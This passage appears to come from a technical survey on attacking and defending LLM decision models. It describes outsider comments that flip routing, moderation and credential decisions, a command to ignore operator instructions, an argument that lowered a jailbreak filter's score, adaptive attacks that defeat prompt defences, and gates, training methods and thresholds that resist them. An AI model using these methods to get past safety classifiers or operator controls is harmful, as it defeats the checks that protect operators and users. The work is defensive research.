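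Reinterpreting the criterion was the most effective way of arguing, and accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. Without it, the attack still flipped 15 of 58 decisions, compared with 20 in the matching full run, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a better model, GPT-6 Luna, to write the comments had a larger effect, raising the success rate after a check for new facts from 34% to 58%. The main results therefore probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

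### When a changed answer is an error

A flip shows that the added text influenced the model. It shows an error only if the original answer is still right.

This matters most for Xu and colleagues' attack, which allows new facts as long as the right answer stays the same. When Wang and colleagues reran the attack on Jev, it succeeded 125 times. A language model that took no part in the attacks classified 99 of those successes as adding new facts, and only 24 of the 125 passed the full check. Some of the changed answers in those 99 cases could therefore be correct.

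But the attack didn't seem to succeed by changing the right answer. Xu and colleagues had three people judge 250 successful additions from all four systems, mixed with 100 that had failed. The judges didn't know which additions had worked or what answer the attacker wanted. For 91.6% of the successful additions, at least two judges found that the addition fitted naturally, kept the original answer right and added no decisive evidence. The figure for the failed additions was similar, at 93.0%.

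The two checks can both be right, because one tests whether the text adds a fact and the other tests whether it changes the answer. In that case, most of the flips are errors even though most of the texts add facts. But it may be hard to judge consistently whether a text changes the answer. When Wang and colleagues had two annotators judge this, agreement was only 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and clearer instructions raised it only to 0.14. Xu and colleagues' judges reached 0.79 on whether the original answer was still right. The samples and instructions differed, so it isn't clear why one group agreed so much better.

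Hu and colleagues' results show how much such judgements can affect an attack rate. Their review removed 28% of the proposed variants, mostly because the edit had changed the right answer. The attacks flipped 55.1% of Jev's correct decisions when every variant was included, 46.3% when the rejected variants were excluded, and 32.3% when the rejected variants were counted as failures.

Wang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by ruling out new facts. If the facts and the question stay the same, the right answer should too, so changing a correct decision makes it wrong. Their attack resembles the "consistent" attacks on the linear model, which exploit only what the model weighs wrongly. It flipped 75 of 216 correct decisions on Jev (34.7%). The independent check passed 65 of those flips, or 30.1% of the 216 decisions.

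The attack succeeded more often against five other models than against Jev. It flipped 47% to 67% of the other models' decisions and 15% to 31% of Jev's, counting only decisions that both Jev and the model compared with it had got right. For Kev, a family of open decision models, the success rate fell from 62% at 0.8 billion parameters to 48% at 4 billion, but was still 47% at 9 billion.

A human audit supports the claim that LEVER's comments add no facts. Two annotators examined 30 random successes from each attack without knowing which attack had produced them. Both annotators found a new fact in 17 of the successes from Xu and colleagues' attack, but in none of LEVER's. Under a stricter rule, which rejects a success if either annotator found any violation, 27 of LEVER's successes were valid, compared with 4 from Xu and colleagues' attack. The annotators agreed well on whether the text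 added a new fact, with an agreement score of 0.78.

Even when a comment adds no facts, the right answer may depend on how one reads the question. If a complaint is about a debt collector's report to a credit bureau, a comment could argue that the report is the real subject and that the case belongs with credit reporting, and some readers would agree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that readers might regard reinterpreting the criterion as changing the question. Their attack was also most successful on MuSR's long stories, where the question leaves the most room for interpretation. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the attack changes a model's answers than that it makes them wrong, especially on questions without a clear rule.

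For an operator, a change caused by a new fact can still be harmful. Xu and colleagues' judges and Wang and colleagues' annotators both treated the added text as true, but a customer can lie. A router that relies on a false statement about a mortgage gives an answer that fits the text but is wrong for the actual case. Wang and colleagues therefore count a change as legitimate only if it comes from a source the operator has authorised to supply facts. Their defence, the Provenance Gate, applies the same rule.

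## Confidence thresholds under attack

A wrong answer usually does more harm if software acts on it before anyone checks it, so many operators set a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the bank's software would forward a complaint at once if the router gave debt collection a probability of 0.95, but a member of staff would read it first if the probability was 0.62.

A threshold is easiest to choose when the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. Suppose a misrouted complaint costs the bank $100 and a review that always finds the right team costs $5. A review then saves money on average when the chance of an error is above 5%, so the threshold should be 0.95.

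### The benefit without an attacker

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested this kind of rule on ordinary inputs. Jev picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. If the larger average was at least 0.9, they accepted Jev's verdict. Otherwise they used GPT-6 Astra's verdict, with this stronger model taking the place of the human reviewer. They chose the threshold on 96 pairs and applied it to 1,610 others.

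| Pairs | Jev alone | With the threshold | GPT-6 Astra alone | Sent to GPT-6 Astra | Jev's errors among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 everyday comparisons | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 82% |
| 270 hard questions | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 90% |
| all 1,610 | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 85% |

Across all pairs, the combination was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, where Jev was weaker, the researchers used stricter thresholds. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly but escalated 74% of the pairs.

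The threshold worked less well when the wrong response was more elaborately written. Among verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9, Jev's error rate was 7.9% on those pairs, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. Nobody had optimised these responses to mislead Jev, as an attacker would.

### The extra shift an attacker needs

The operator applies the threshold after the attack, to a probability that the attacker has already influenced. Suppose there are two options, the clean margin is m in log-odds, and the threshold corresponds to log-odds of t. An attacker who wants a wrong answer that nobody reviews has to flip the decision and then build a lead of t for the wrong answer. The condition for success changes from S ≥ m to

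S ≥ m + t

The right answer falls below the threshold much sooner, once the shift exceeds m − t. The table shows both limits for a decision with a clean probability of 0.97, or a margin of 3.48.

| Threshold | Shift that sends the right answer to review | Shift that flips the answer | Shift that gets a wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.63 | 3.48 | 4.32 |
| 0.85 | 1.74 | 3.48 | 5.21 |
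| 0.95 | 0.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |

A stricter confidence threshold makes it harder for an attacker to cause errors that escape review, but it also makes unnecessary reviews easier to trigger. It offers little protection if the attacker can shift the log-odds far beyond the decision boundary. The margin on the clean input would be a better warning, but the operator sees only the attacked input. *One Word Opens the Gate* found that a reversed decision on the attacked input looked about as confident as the original decision.

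Attacks can also destroy the calibration that the threshold relies on. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four decision models 1,440 synthetic browser tasks. On the attacked pages, an outsider's comment stated either a false result or a false interpretation of the data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.6 percentage points on clean pages and more than 36 points under either attack. In six of the eight combinations of model and attack, most errors had a confidence of at least 0.8.

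A stricter threshold sometimes raised the share of errors among the accepted answers. This can happen when an attack leaves wrong answers with higher probabilities than right ones. For example, if 500 right answers each have a probability of 0.90 and 300 wrong ones each have 0.97, a threshold of 0.85 accepts all 800. Of these, 37.5% are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 rejects all the right answers and accepts all the wrong ones, so the error share rises to 100%.

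### Results at a threshold of 0.85

Birur and colleagues took the decisions that each model had made with a probability of at least 0.85 before the attack and counted how often the attacker's chosen answer then reached 0.85 too. This happened in 0.3% to 4.9% of attacks on Jev 1.13, Jev 1.14, Strands Decider and clef, about one in five on decider-4b and GPT-6 Luna, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5.

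The threshold caught most successful attacks on four of the seven models. When an attack succeeded, each of those four gave the wrong answer a median probability between 0.61 and 0.75, while GLiNER2.5 gave it 0.99. In the leaked-password case, Jev 1.13 gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.84 and Jev 1.14 gave it 0.80. A threshold of 0.85 would have sent both answers to a person, but one of 0.8 would have accepted them.

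These rates are lower limits, because the search stopped once the target led by 0.2 in log-odds, which with two options is a probability of only 0.55. The program also removed parts of the added text if the target kept its lead without them, which probably reduced confidence further. An attacker who knew about the threshold would keep searching. Raising the median probabilities, which ranged from 0.61 to 0.75, to 0.85 would take another 0.6 to 1.3 in log-odds with two options. Nobody has yet tested how often an attacker would succeed.

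The threshold also worked on Jev in the moderation test of *Same Attack, Different Judge*. Under the most effective attack, Jev passed seven of the 79 requests it had flagged, but its confidence was low each time, so a rule that sends uncertain verdicts to a person would have caught them.

### Filling the review queue

An attack that fails to change the answer can still create work for reviewers. Birur and colleagues report that failed attacks pushed 66% to 91% of attacked confident decisions below 0.85. These percentages must be shares of the failed attacks, because failed attacks on GLiNER2.5 and Luna made up far less than 66% of all attacked decisions. On the browser tasks, the false comments lowered the probability of the right answer in 87% to 99% of the cases the models had got right, so even clumsy attacks tend to move decisions toward review.

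A customer who files many complaints could burden the bank's staff without any of this, simply by writing unclear ones. Flooding is more serious when an attacker can add text to other people's cases, for example through a web page that many AI agents read. The attacker could then delay honest cases and leave reviewers less time for the harmful ones. In the moderation test, Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests without any attack, so the review queue may already be long.

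### An example with 1,000 attacked decisions

Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 correct decisions, each with a clean probability above 0.95. Without the attack, software would accept all of them at any of the three thresholds below. We assume that 300 attacks change the answer and 700 fail.

| Outcome | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, accepted | 120 | 49 | 10 |
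| wrong, sent to review | 180 | 251 | 290 |
| right, sent to review | 350 | 560 | 660 |
| right, accepted | 350 | 140 | 40 |
| total reviews | 530 | 811 | 950 |

Only two of these numbers come from published rates, and the others are illustrative. The 49 accepted errors are the top of Birur and colleagues' range for the four more resistant models. The 560 unnecessary reviews are 80% of the failed attacks, within their range of 66% to 91%. At 0.85, there would be about 200 accepted errors on Luna and nearly 900 on GLiNER2.5.

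At $100 per error and $5 per review, the totals are $14,650, $8,955 and $5,750, so the strictest threshold is the cheapest. But this assumes the bank has enough staff for 950 reviews. If it doesn't, it may lower the threshold to clear the queue. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.7 would save 281 reviews but let through 71 more errors. An attacker who wants wrong answers accepted could therefore benefit from flooding the queue first.

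### The gate in JevAdvBench

Hu and colleagues tested a gate from TypeSafe's documentation that accepts an answer if Jev's confidence field, rather than the largest probability, is at least 0.8. For multiple-choice questions, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a largest probability of 0.90 with two options, 0.85 with four and 0.83 with seven, so the gate is about as strict as Birur and colleagues' threshold.

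The test used questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. When these were sent again unchanged, 99.4% of the answers still passed the threshold and none were wrong. Under attack, 58.7% passed, and 23.5% of those were wrong. That is 138 wrong automatic actions and 413 reviews per 1,000 attacked requests. With a threshold of 0.99, and only questions that Jev had originally answered with at least that confidence, there would be about 30 wrong actions and 623 reviews per 1,000.

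Averaged over twelve kinds of edit, 13.8% of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action, but the most effective edits succeeded far more often. When the attacker added a command to ignore the operator's instructions, 42.1% of answers passed the confidence threshold and 98.1% of those were wrong, so about 41% of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. With a flawed argument, the figure was about 27%. Since an attacker would choose the most effective edit, an operator should plan for these higher rates rather than the average.

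They are also far above the 4.9% limit in Birur and colleagues' results, which include the same version of Jev. The tasks and texts differ, and Hu and colleagues count any wrong answer, not only the attacker's target. The search method probably matters too, because Hu and colleagues' program tries up to 24 texts per round and keeps the one that moves the decision farthest, so it often goes well past the boundary. Jev's good results at 0.85 may therefore depend on the attacker stopping early.

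The table compares the gate's results on Jev with those on four of the open models that received the same texts.

| Model | Answers that still passed | Wrong among those | Wrong automatic actions, of all attacked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| Decider-4B | 78.5% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| Open-Jev-9B | 72.2% | 28.5% | 20.6% |
| CLM | 77.6% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| Kev-4B | 51.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

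The attacks flipped 41.7% of Kev-4B's correct decisions, nearly as many as on Jev, but few of its wrong answers were confident. A model can therefore be easy to manipulate and still work fairly well with a threshold, though many decisions will need review. The rates for the other models are lower limits, because nobody searched for attack texts against them directly.

### Escalating to another model

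A second model that reviews the decision also reads the attacker's text. Birur and colleagues found 641 attacks in which all seven models started from a correct decision. Separate searches against each model succeeded on all seven in 72 of these attacks, and on at least one model in every attack. However, the attacker needed a different text for each model, and a single text that fools both the first model and the reviewer is harder to find.

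A reviewer that reasons before answering may be more resistant. On 48 of the browser tasks, Luna answered 38.5% of attacked inputs correctly through the Decisions API and 95.8% when it first reasoned briefly, using fewer than 30 tokens on average. But the comments on those pages were fixed in advance, and in Birur and colleagues' tests, a search aimed at Luna still succeeded in about 60% of attempts when Luna reasoned in chat. A human reviewer has a better chance of noticing the texts from those tests, because they openly state the answer the attacker wants, but may miss an addition that reads more naturally.

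### How to validate a threshold

1. **Choose a starting threshold on clean cases.** *JEV-as-a-Judge* recommends about 100 labelled cases from the operator's own task. For each case, let d be 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. Take the lowest threshold for which

   mean(d) − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

   where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of cases. This allows for bad luck in a small sample. In the researchers' simulations, thresholds chosen on the mean alone lost more than two points of accuracy 40% to 50% of the time, compared with about 5% for this rule.

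2. **Search for confident errors.** Let the attack continue until a wrong answer passes the threshold, and report such errors as a share of all attacked cases. If 100 independent attacks produce none, the true rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300.

3. **Search separately for extra reviews.** Here the attack succeeds if it pushes a right answer below the threshold. Compare the resulting number of reviews with what the staff can handle.

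4. **Set both limits before testing.** Hu and colleagues use at most 10% wrong automatic actions and at least 60% automation as an example. Jev missed both, and of the nine models in their main comparison only CLM met both, though it was right on only about half of the clean questions.

5. **Check the option names.** *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* found that misleading names can make wrong answers more confident than right ones, so that the threshold accepts the wrong cases and escalates the right ones. The threshold can't detect this, but asking again with the options written differently can.

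6. **Repeat the tests for each task, model version and interface.** Report the most effective attack on each task as well as the average, and use the confidence measure that the live system uses.

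## Limiting what outsiders can write into a decision

A confidence threshold leaves the attacker's text in the input and acts on the resulting probability. An operator can also try to reduce how far an attacker can shift that probability, by limiting the influence of outside text. The weakest way is to ask the model to discount that text, and the strongest is to leave it out of the model call that determines the answer.

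### Instructions and markers

Wang and colleagues tested six defences in which Jev still reads the outside comments. The "instruction" defence adds a statement to the prompt that the comments are unverified opinions and shouldn't change the answer. "Delimiting" encloses the comments in markers, and "datamarking" replaces every space in them with a marker. The "sandwich" repeats the task after the comments. The "confidence gate" applies a threshold to Jev's confidence. The "probe filter" uses Jev to check whether the comments reinterpret the question's rule, and discards them if Jev answers yes.

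| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked, of 75 | Adaptive successes, without and with the defence | Correct answers without comments, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 219 |
| instruction | 41 | 20 and 14 of 59 | 220 |
| delimiting | 43 | 20 and 14 of 59 | 214 |
| datamarking | 37 | 21 and 16 of 60 | 215 |
| sandwich | 31 | 21 and 13 of 59 | 219 |
| confidence gate | 48 | 21 and 13 of 60 | sends 26% of correct answers to review |
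| probe filter | 49 | 21 and 8 of 60 | 219 |

The replayed attacks are the 75 sets of comments that had flipped undefended Jev in LEVER's earlier search. The adaptive test reran that search with each defence in place, so the attacker could look for comments that worked despite it. Delimiting blocked 57% of the replayed attacks but reduced adaptive successes by only 30%, so an operator who tests a defence only with old attacks will probably overestimate it. Each adaptive test ran only once, and LEVER's successes vary by a few from run to run. The differences between 13, 14 and 16 may therefore be due to chance.

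The probe filter did best, but the attacker could work around it too. The filter flagged 46 of the 51 replayed comments that reinterpreted the question's criterion, but six of the eight successes in the new search used other ways of arguing. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many helpful comments the filter would discard.

The best prompt defence also depends on the model. On Strands Decider, datamarking blocked 20 of 57 replayed attacks and the instruction blocked 2. On the largest Kev model, datamarking blocked 8 of 43, the fewest of the four prompt defences, and delimiting blocked 20.

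Results from working software are no better. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Nudge the Judge*, attacked open-source programs that act on Jev's answers, and tried seven defences on 183 cases from ten of them. Without a defence, the attacks changed the program's decision in 78.7% of cases. Delimiting was again the best prompt defence, but the attacks still worked in 68.9% of cases. Asking Jev three times and taking the majority answer left the success rate at 77.6%, which is unsurprising because Jev usually repeats its answer. Some of the attacks removed information from the text, so a few of the changed decisions may have been right.

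A stronger attacker can defeat these defences almost completely. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested the sandwich and Spotlighting, the technique behind delimiting and datamarking, on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. LEVER's comments couldn't contain commands or new facts, so its adaptive results probably understate what an unrestricted attacker could do to Jev.

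### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Someone who has a model's weights can train it to follow the user's request rather than instructions in outside text. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) puts untrusted text in its own message type and plants an unrelated instruction in it. The original model writes two answers, one to the user's request without the planted instruction and one to the planted instruction alone. The model is then trained to prefer the first.

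When the planted instruction always came at the end, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own, and completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks. Placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning raised this to 84.5%. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links such shortcuts to false refusals and worse results on harmless inputs.

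Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, the benchmark from which Wu and Lim took their cases. But *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per AgentDojo task succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 8.8% against the paper's own method.

SecPO differs from Meta-SecAlign in two ways. It trains on strong attacks, each the best of 240 attempts, and it changes the model that training uses as a reference. Meta-SecAlign's training keeps the new model close to the original model's behaviour on attacked inputs, which is exactly the behaviour that needs to change. SecPO uses an ideal reference model instead:

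π_ideal(y | attacked input) = π_original(y | clean input)

Here π is the probability that a model assigns to an answer y. The ideal model answers an attacked input as the original model would if the planted instruction weren't there. No such model exists, but the researchers can get its answers during training by running the original model on the clean inputs, which they still have because they planted the instructions themselves.

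These results come from testing models that write text and use tools against attacks that plant a task for the model to carry out. LEVER's comments contain no instruction, so this training is unlikely to teach a model to ignore them. A filter that looks for commands has the same weakness. Hu and colleagues found that only 17 of their flawed arguments contained words typical of commands, and the others still flipped 77.6% of Jev's correct decisions.

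In principle, SecPO's reference could be extended to arguments by training a decision model to give the same answer it gives on clean input, whatever an outsider adds. An operator could try this with Strands Decider or decider-4b, whose weights are public. Further training on ordinary tasks doesn't seem to be enough. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of a small open decision model that differed only by an added stage of reinforcement learning, and the same attacks flipped 45.7% of correct decisions in both versions.

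### How the Provenance Gate works

The ideal answer in SecPO is the one the model would give without the attack. Wang and colleagues' Provenance Gate gets such an answer directly by removing the outsider's text and querying the model again. It requires a trusted record of the case and sorts later entries by author. Entries are authorised if they come from people the operator allows to supply facts, such as staff, and unauthorised otherwise.

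1. The model decides on the record alone.
2. When new entries arrive, the model decides on the record with all of them.
3. The gate removes the unauthorised entries and asks again. The result is the trusted decision. If no authorised entry has arrived, this is the decision from step 1, and no new call is necessary.
4. In the same call, the gate asks whether any authorised entry changes the rule for deciding, as opposed to the facts. If the trusted decision differs from the one in step 1, the gate accepts it only if the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise a person decides. A person also decides if the trusted answer lies exactly on the decision boundary.
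5. The gate returns the trusted decision. If the decision in step 2 was different, the gate holds that change and reports that outside text caused it.

Suppose the bank's payment system opens a support ticket because it recorded two $80 charges on a customer's card. The model must send the ticket to either the card payments team or the fraud team. An employee adds a correction saying that the second charge came from a shop the customer has never used. The shop wants to avoid a fraud inquiry, so it comments that two equal charges are normally a duplicate payment. The table shows possible margins.

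| What the model reads | Lead of card payments over fraud, in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| record | 1.5 | card payments |
| record, correction and comment | 0.8 | card payments |
| record and correction | −1.0 | fraud |

The correction moves the margin by 2.5 toward fraud, and the comment moves it back by 1.8. The gate returns "fraud" and reports that the shop's comment would have changed the answer.

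This example also shows why the gate always computes the trusted decision. The gate could save computation by doing so only when the new entries changed the original answer. Here, the answer was "card payments" both before and after the entries arrived, so that version would not detect that the comment had cancelled a valid correction. If the employee had written that the fraud team now handles all double charges, the entry would have changed the rule, and the gate should have sent the ticket to a person.

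### The proof and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues prove that unauthorised text can't change what the gate returns. The proof lists everything the result depends on:

first decision = M(record)

trusted decision, rule check = M(record + authorised entries)

result = G(first decision, trusted decision, rule check)

M is the model and G is the gate's fixed procedure. Neither of these calls to the model contains an unauthorised entry, so rewriting those entries can't change the result. The decision on the full input affects only the report. Someone who can write only unauthorised entries therefore can't shift the returned answer, however small the decision's margin. The proof doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because the model can still misjudge the trusted material.

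The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but Jev does so only approximately. Its answers can therefore vary, although an outsider's words still don't influence them. However, if every new comment triggers a new call, an outsider could keep posting until a close decision flips by chance. The operator can prevent this by storing the trusted decision until an authorised entry arrives.

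It also assumes that the application labels every entry with the right author. The gate can't detect unlabelled text that an attacker has inserted into the record, as in JevOut, or an entry from a hijacked staff account. Labels can also be wrong without a break-in, so that an outsider's words count as authorised. This can happen when an employee pastes a customer's claim into a staff note, or when software adds a summary of the comments to the record.

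To check where outside text ends up, operators can use the method of Luo and colleagues, who placed a harmless, unique marker in each outside field, ran the program, and looked for the marker in what Jev received. Of the 356 popular programs they inspected, 228 passed outside text to Jev in a way that an attacker might exploit.

### Cost and effect on authorised updates

The gate needs at most one call beyond those in steps 1 and 2. An operator who normally calls the model once, when the ticket is complete, doesn't yet have a decision based on the record alone. If there are authorised entries, that operator needs two calls instead of one, or three to learn when outside text would have changed the answer.

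In the replay test, the gate blocked all 75 attacks on Jev. It held 74 of the changes and sent one case to a person because the clean answer lay on a decision boundary. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the test had no authorised entries and the gate therefore returned the answers Jev had given before the comments arrived. The test included only cases where those answers were right. Wang and colleagues didn't run an adaptive attack because the proof rules out success under its assumptions.

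The test of authorised updates is more informative, because a gate that blocked every change would be useless. The researchers wrote 18 records whose correct answers follow from an explicit rule. Each record had one authorised change of facts, and together the records had 42 unauthorised variants.

| Model | Unauthorised variants followed without the gate | Authorised changes wrongly stopped by the gate | Accuracy with the gate |
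|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 11.9% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Laya | 56.2% | 0% | 95.7% |
| Kev-0.8B | 46.2% | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| Kev-4B | 7.1% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Kev-9B | 0.0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Strands Decider | 21.6% | 6.2% | 77.4% |

With the gate, no model followed any unauthorised variant. On the smallest Kev model, the rule check often mistook a change of facts for a change of rule, which creates work for staff but doesn't help an attacker. The evidence for Jev is encouraging but comes from at most 18 authorised changes, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 15%. The last column shows that the gate can't make up for a weak model. Kev-9B followed no unauthorised variant even without the gate, yet a quarter of its answers were wrong.

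### True information from outsiders

The gate ignores honest comments along with hostile ones. Suppose the shop in the example truthfully writes that the customer's daughter made the second purchase with the same card. The fraud team may well not be needed, but the gate still returns "fraud". The comment can affect the decision only if an employee checks it and adds the result as an authorised entry.

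Wang and colleagues justify this with a result from game theory about "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. If the interests of sender and receiver differ enough, a rational receiver ignores such messages. But most customers, like the bank, want their complaint to reach the right team, so their comments often contain useful information. If comments correct 40 wrong decisions for every 10 right ones they spoil, ignoring them all makes the model less accurate. The gate is easier to justify when outsiders rarely know anything that is missing from the record, or when one manipulated decision does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

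Staff can recover some of the information the gate ignores by reading the comments that would have changed an answer. This gives attackers another way to fill the review queue, so the operator may have to limit how many comments each outsider can post.

### When the attacker wrote the main evidence

The gate does not help if the attacker supplies the record. Birur and colleagues chose tasks in which the decision rests on one main text, such as a complaint, a contract clause or a code change, and the person with a stake in the decision often wrote that text. The attacker-control fraction is then close to 1. Without the text, the model has only the question, the menu and perhaps a few account details, so there is no trusted decision to fall back on. An operator could save the first version of a complaint and treat later additions as unauthorised, but a dishonest customer can include the misleading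 text from the start.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Agentgateway, open-source software that passes users' requests to chat models. Agentgateway can use Jev to score each request for signs of a jailbreak, an attempt to make the chat model drop its safety rules, and it rejects requests that score 2 or more out of 3. The requester writes everything that Jev judges, and no person reviews the result. One jailbreak scored 2.5, but its score fell to 1.8 after the researchers inserted an argument that the request was acceptable. In all three trials, Agentgateway then passed the request to the test server that stood in for a chat model.

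**Independent records** give the model information that the attacker can't write. Suppose a customer can word a complaint so that the mortgage team leads by 1.0 in log-odds. If the bank adds its own account list, which shows no mortgage, and this lowers the mortgage team's lead by 3.0, that team is now behind by 2.0. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) suggests that some attacks on Jev may have failed for a similar reason, because other information in the application contradicted the planted text. The record has to be relevant to the decision. An account list, for example, is little help in determining whether a complaint concerns a debt collector or a credit report.

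The operator can also run the model twice, once on the record alone and once with the complaint added, and send the case to a person if the answers differ. Unlike the gate, this check doesn't overrule the complaint, which may be the only source for what went wrong. It helps only when the record contains enough information for the model to give a meaningful answer without the complaint. With several independent sources, the operator can extend this check by comparing them or taking a vote.

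**Structured fields** replace free text with a limited set of values. If a bank's complaint form offers seven products and five kinds of problem, the bank can test all 35 combinations before using the form, whereas it could never test every possible paragraph. The customer can still choose a false value, but can't add an argument or a forged review. Using a language model to fill in the fields from a free-text complaint loses much of this benefit, because an attacker can try to mislead that model.

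**Verification** works when the answer depends on a claim that someone can check. In Birur and colleagues' leaked-password case, 15 to 18 queries were enough to find a sentence that made each of the seven models call a real credential a test value. But the service that issued a credential can often check whether it works. The bank can look up whether a customer paid twice, and a software company can run tests to see whether a new release breaks existing programs. An operator should start by checking the claims that would change the answer if they were false, and pass the results to the model as authorised entries. Verification is less useful for a contract clause, because the wording itself is the evidence and the dispute is about what it means, so a lawyer may have to read it.

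**Separating the decision from the action** limits the damage when the model is wrong. If the model labels a password "test value", the software could move it to the bottom of the review list but not remove it. If the model labels a complaint "mortgage", the software could send it to a team that can return it but not close it. For actions that are hard to undo, the software should require a condition that the attacker's text can't satisfy, such as a successful check or an employee's approval.

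The software's response to uncertainty also matters. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, a trading program acted on warnings from market news only when Jev's confidence was above 0.5. Planted web content lowered the confidence from 0.70 to 0.16, so the program dropped the warning even though Jev still classified the news as negative. A safer program would keep an uncertain warning until someone had looked at it.

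When one answer is clearly more cautious than the others, the operator can let outside text move the decision only toward that answer. A comment could then cause the system to hold a payment but never to release one. An attacker could still delay honest payments, so this rule suits cases where a delay does much less harm than a wrong approval.

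## Widening margins and proving that they hold

The defences described so far limit how far outside text can shift a decision. A developer can also try to widen the margin an attacker has to overcome, by training the model so that its decision boundaries lie farther from the inputs. A wide margin guarantees nothing by itself, because an attacker may find a change the developer never tried. For some decisions, though, a certificate can prove that no change of a stated kind will flip them. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, but certificates based on counting votes also work for text.

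### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer the attacked inputs correctly. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise

average over the training data of max{ loss(x + δ, y; θ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here x is an input, y is its right answer, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the budget. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. If the model correctly classifies every version of x within the budget, the boundary is at least ε from x.

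In practice, an attack has to search for the worst change and may miss it. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that when this happens, the developer minimises a loss smaller than the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training therefore offers no guarantee, and researchers can judge the result only by attacking the finished model.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each of four tests. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

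| Images | Attack budget | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its accuracy under attack | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR10 | straight-line length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 |

The averages include models from as early as 2018, so they probably overstate how much clean accuracy the best current methods lose. But about a quarter of the CIFAR models used extra training data, which should have raised their clean accuracy and made the loss look smaller. The newest model in the collection dates from 2024.

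Further progress seems to require far more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a CIFAR10 model that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images. Its developers estimated that reaching a plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the existing model. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the plateau exists partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. The attack has arguably changed the right answer for those images, so a perfect classifier should change its answer too.

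The same paper cites evidence that larger language models aren't consistently more robust. This fits Wang and colleagues' results on Kev, where increasing the model size from 4 to 9 billion parameters barely reduced the attack's success.

A fixed budget also treats all inputs alike. Suppose one photograph is 0.1 from the boundary, and training can't push the boundary more than 0.3 away from it without misclassifying real examples of another category. A second photograph is already 0.6 away. With ε set to 0.5, training aims for a margin that the first photograph can't reach, and it may not widen the second photograph's margin any further. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead chooses a separate budget for each input. It finds the smallest change that flips the answer and reduces the loss at that point, which pushes the nearest part of the boundary outward.

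However, max-margin training can make margins harder to monitor. Ngnawé and colleagues' logit gap worked worst on a CIFAR10 model trained this way. A developer who widens margins may therefore need the trained distance predictor, or attacks on individual cases, to find the decisions that are still fragile.

### Networks with a limited slope

A developer can also limit the model's sensitivity by design. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can stretch a change in its input, so the whole network can't either. With distances measured as straight lines, the certified radius is

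radius = (largest logit − second-largest logit) / √2

The √2 is there because the two logits can move in opposite directions. If the input moves by a distance d, the gap between the logits can shrink by at most √2 × d.

A limited slope is not enough, because a network with nearly equal logits would have certificates close to zero. The developer therefore also trains the logits to move apart. One common loss is

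max(0, √2 × ε − margin)

where the margin is the right answer's logit minus the largest other logit. The loss is zero only when the model is right and the certificate covers the target distance ε.

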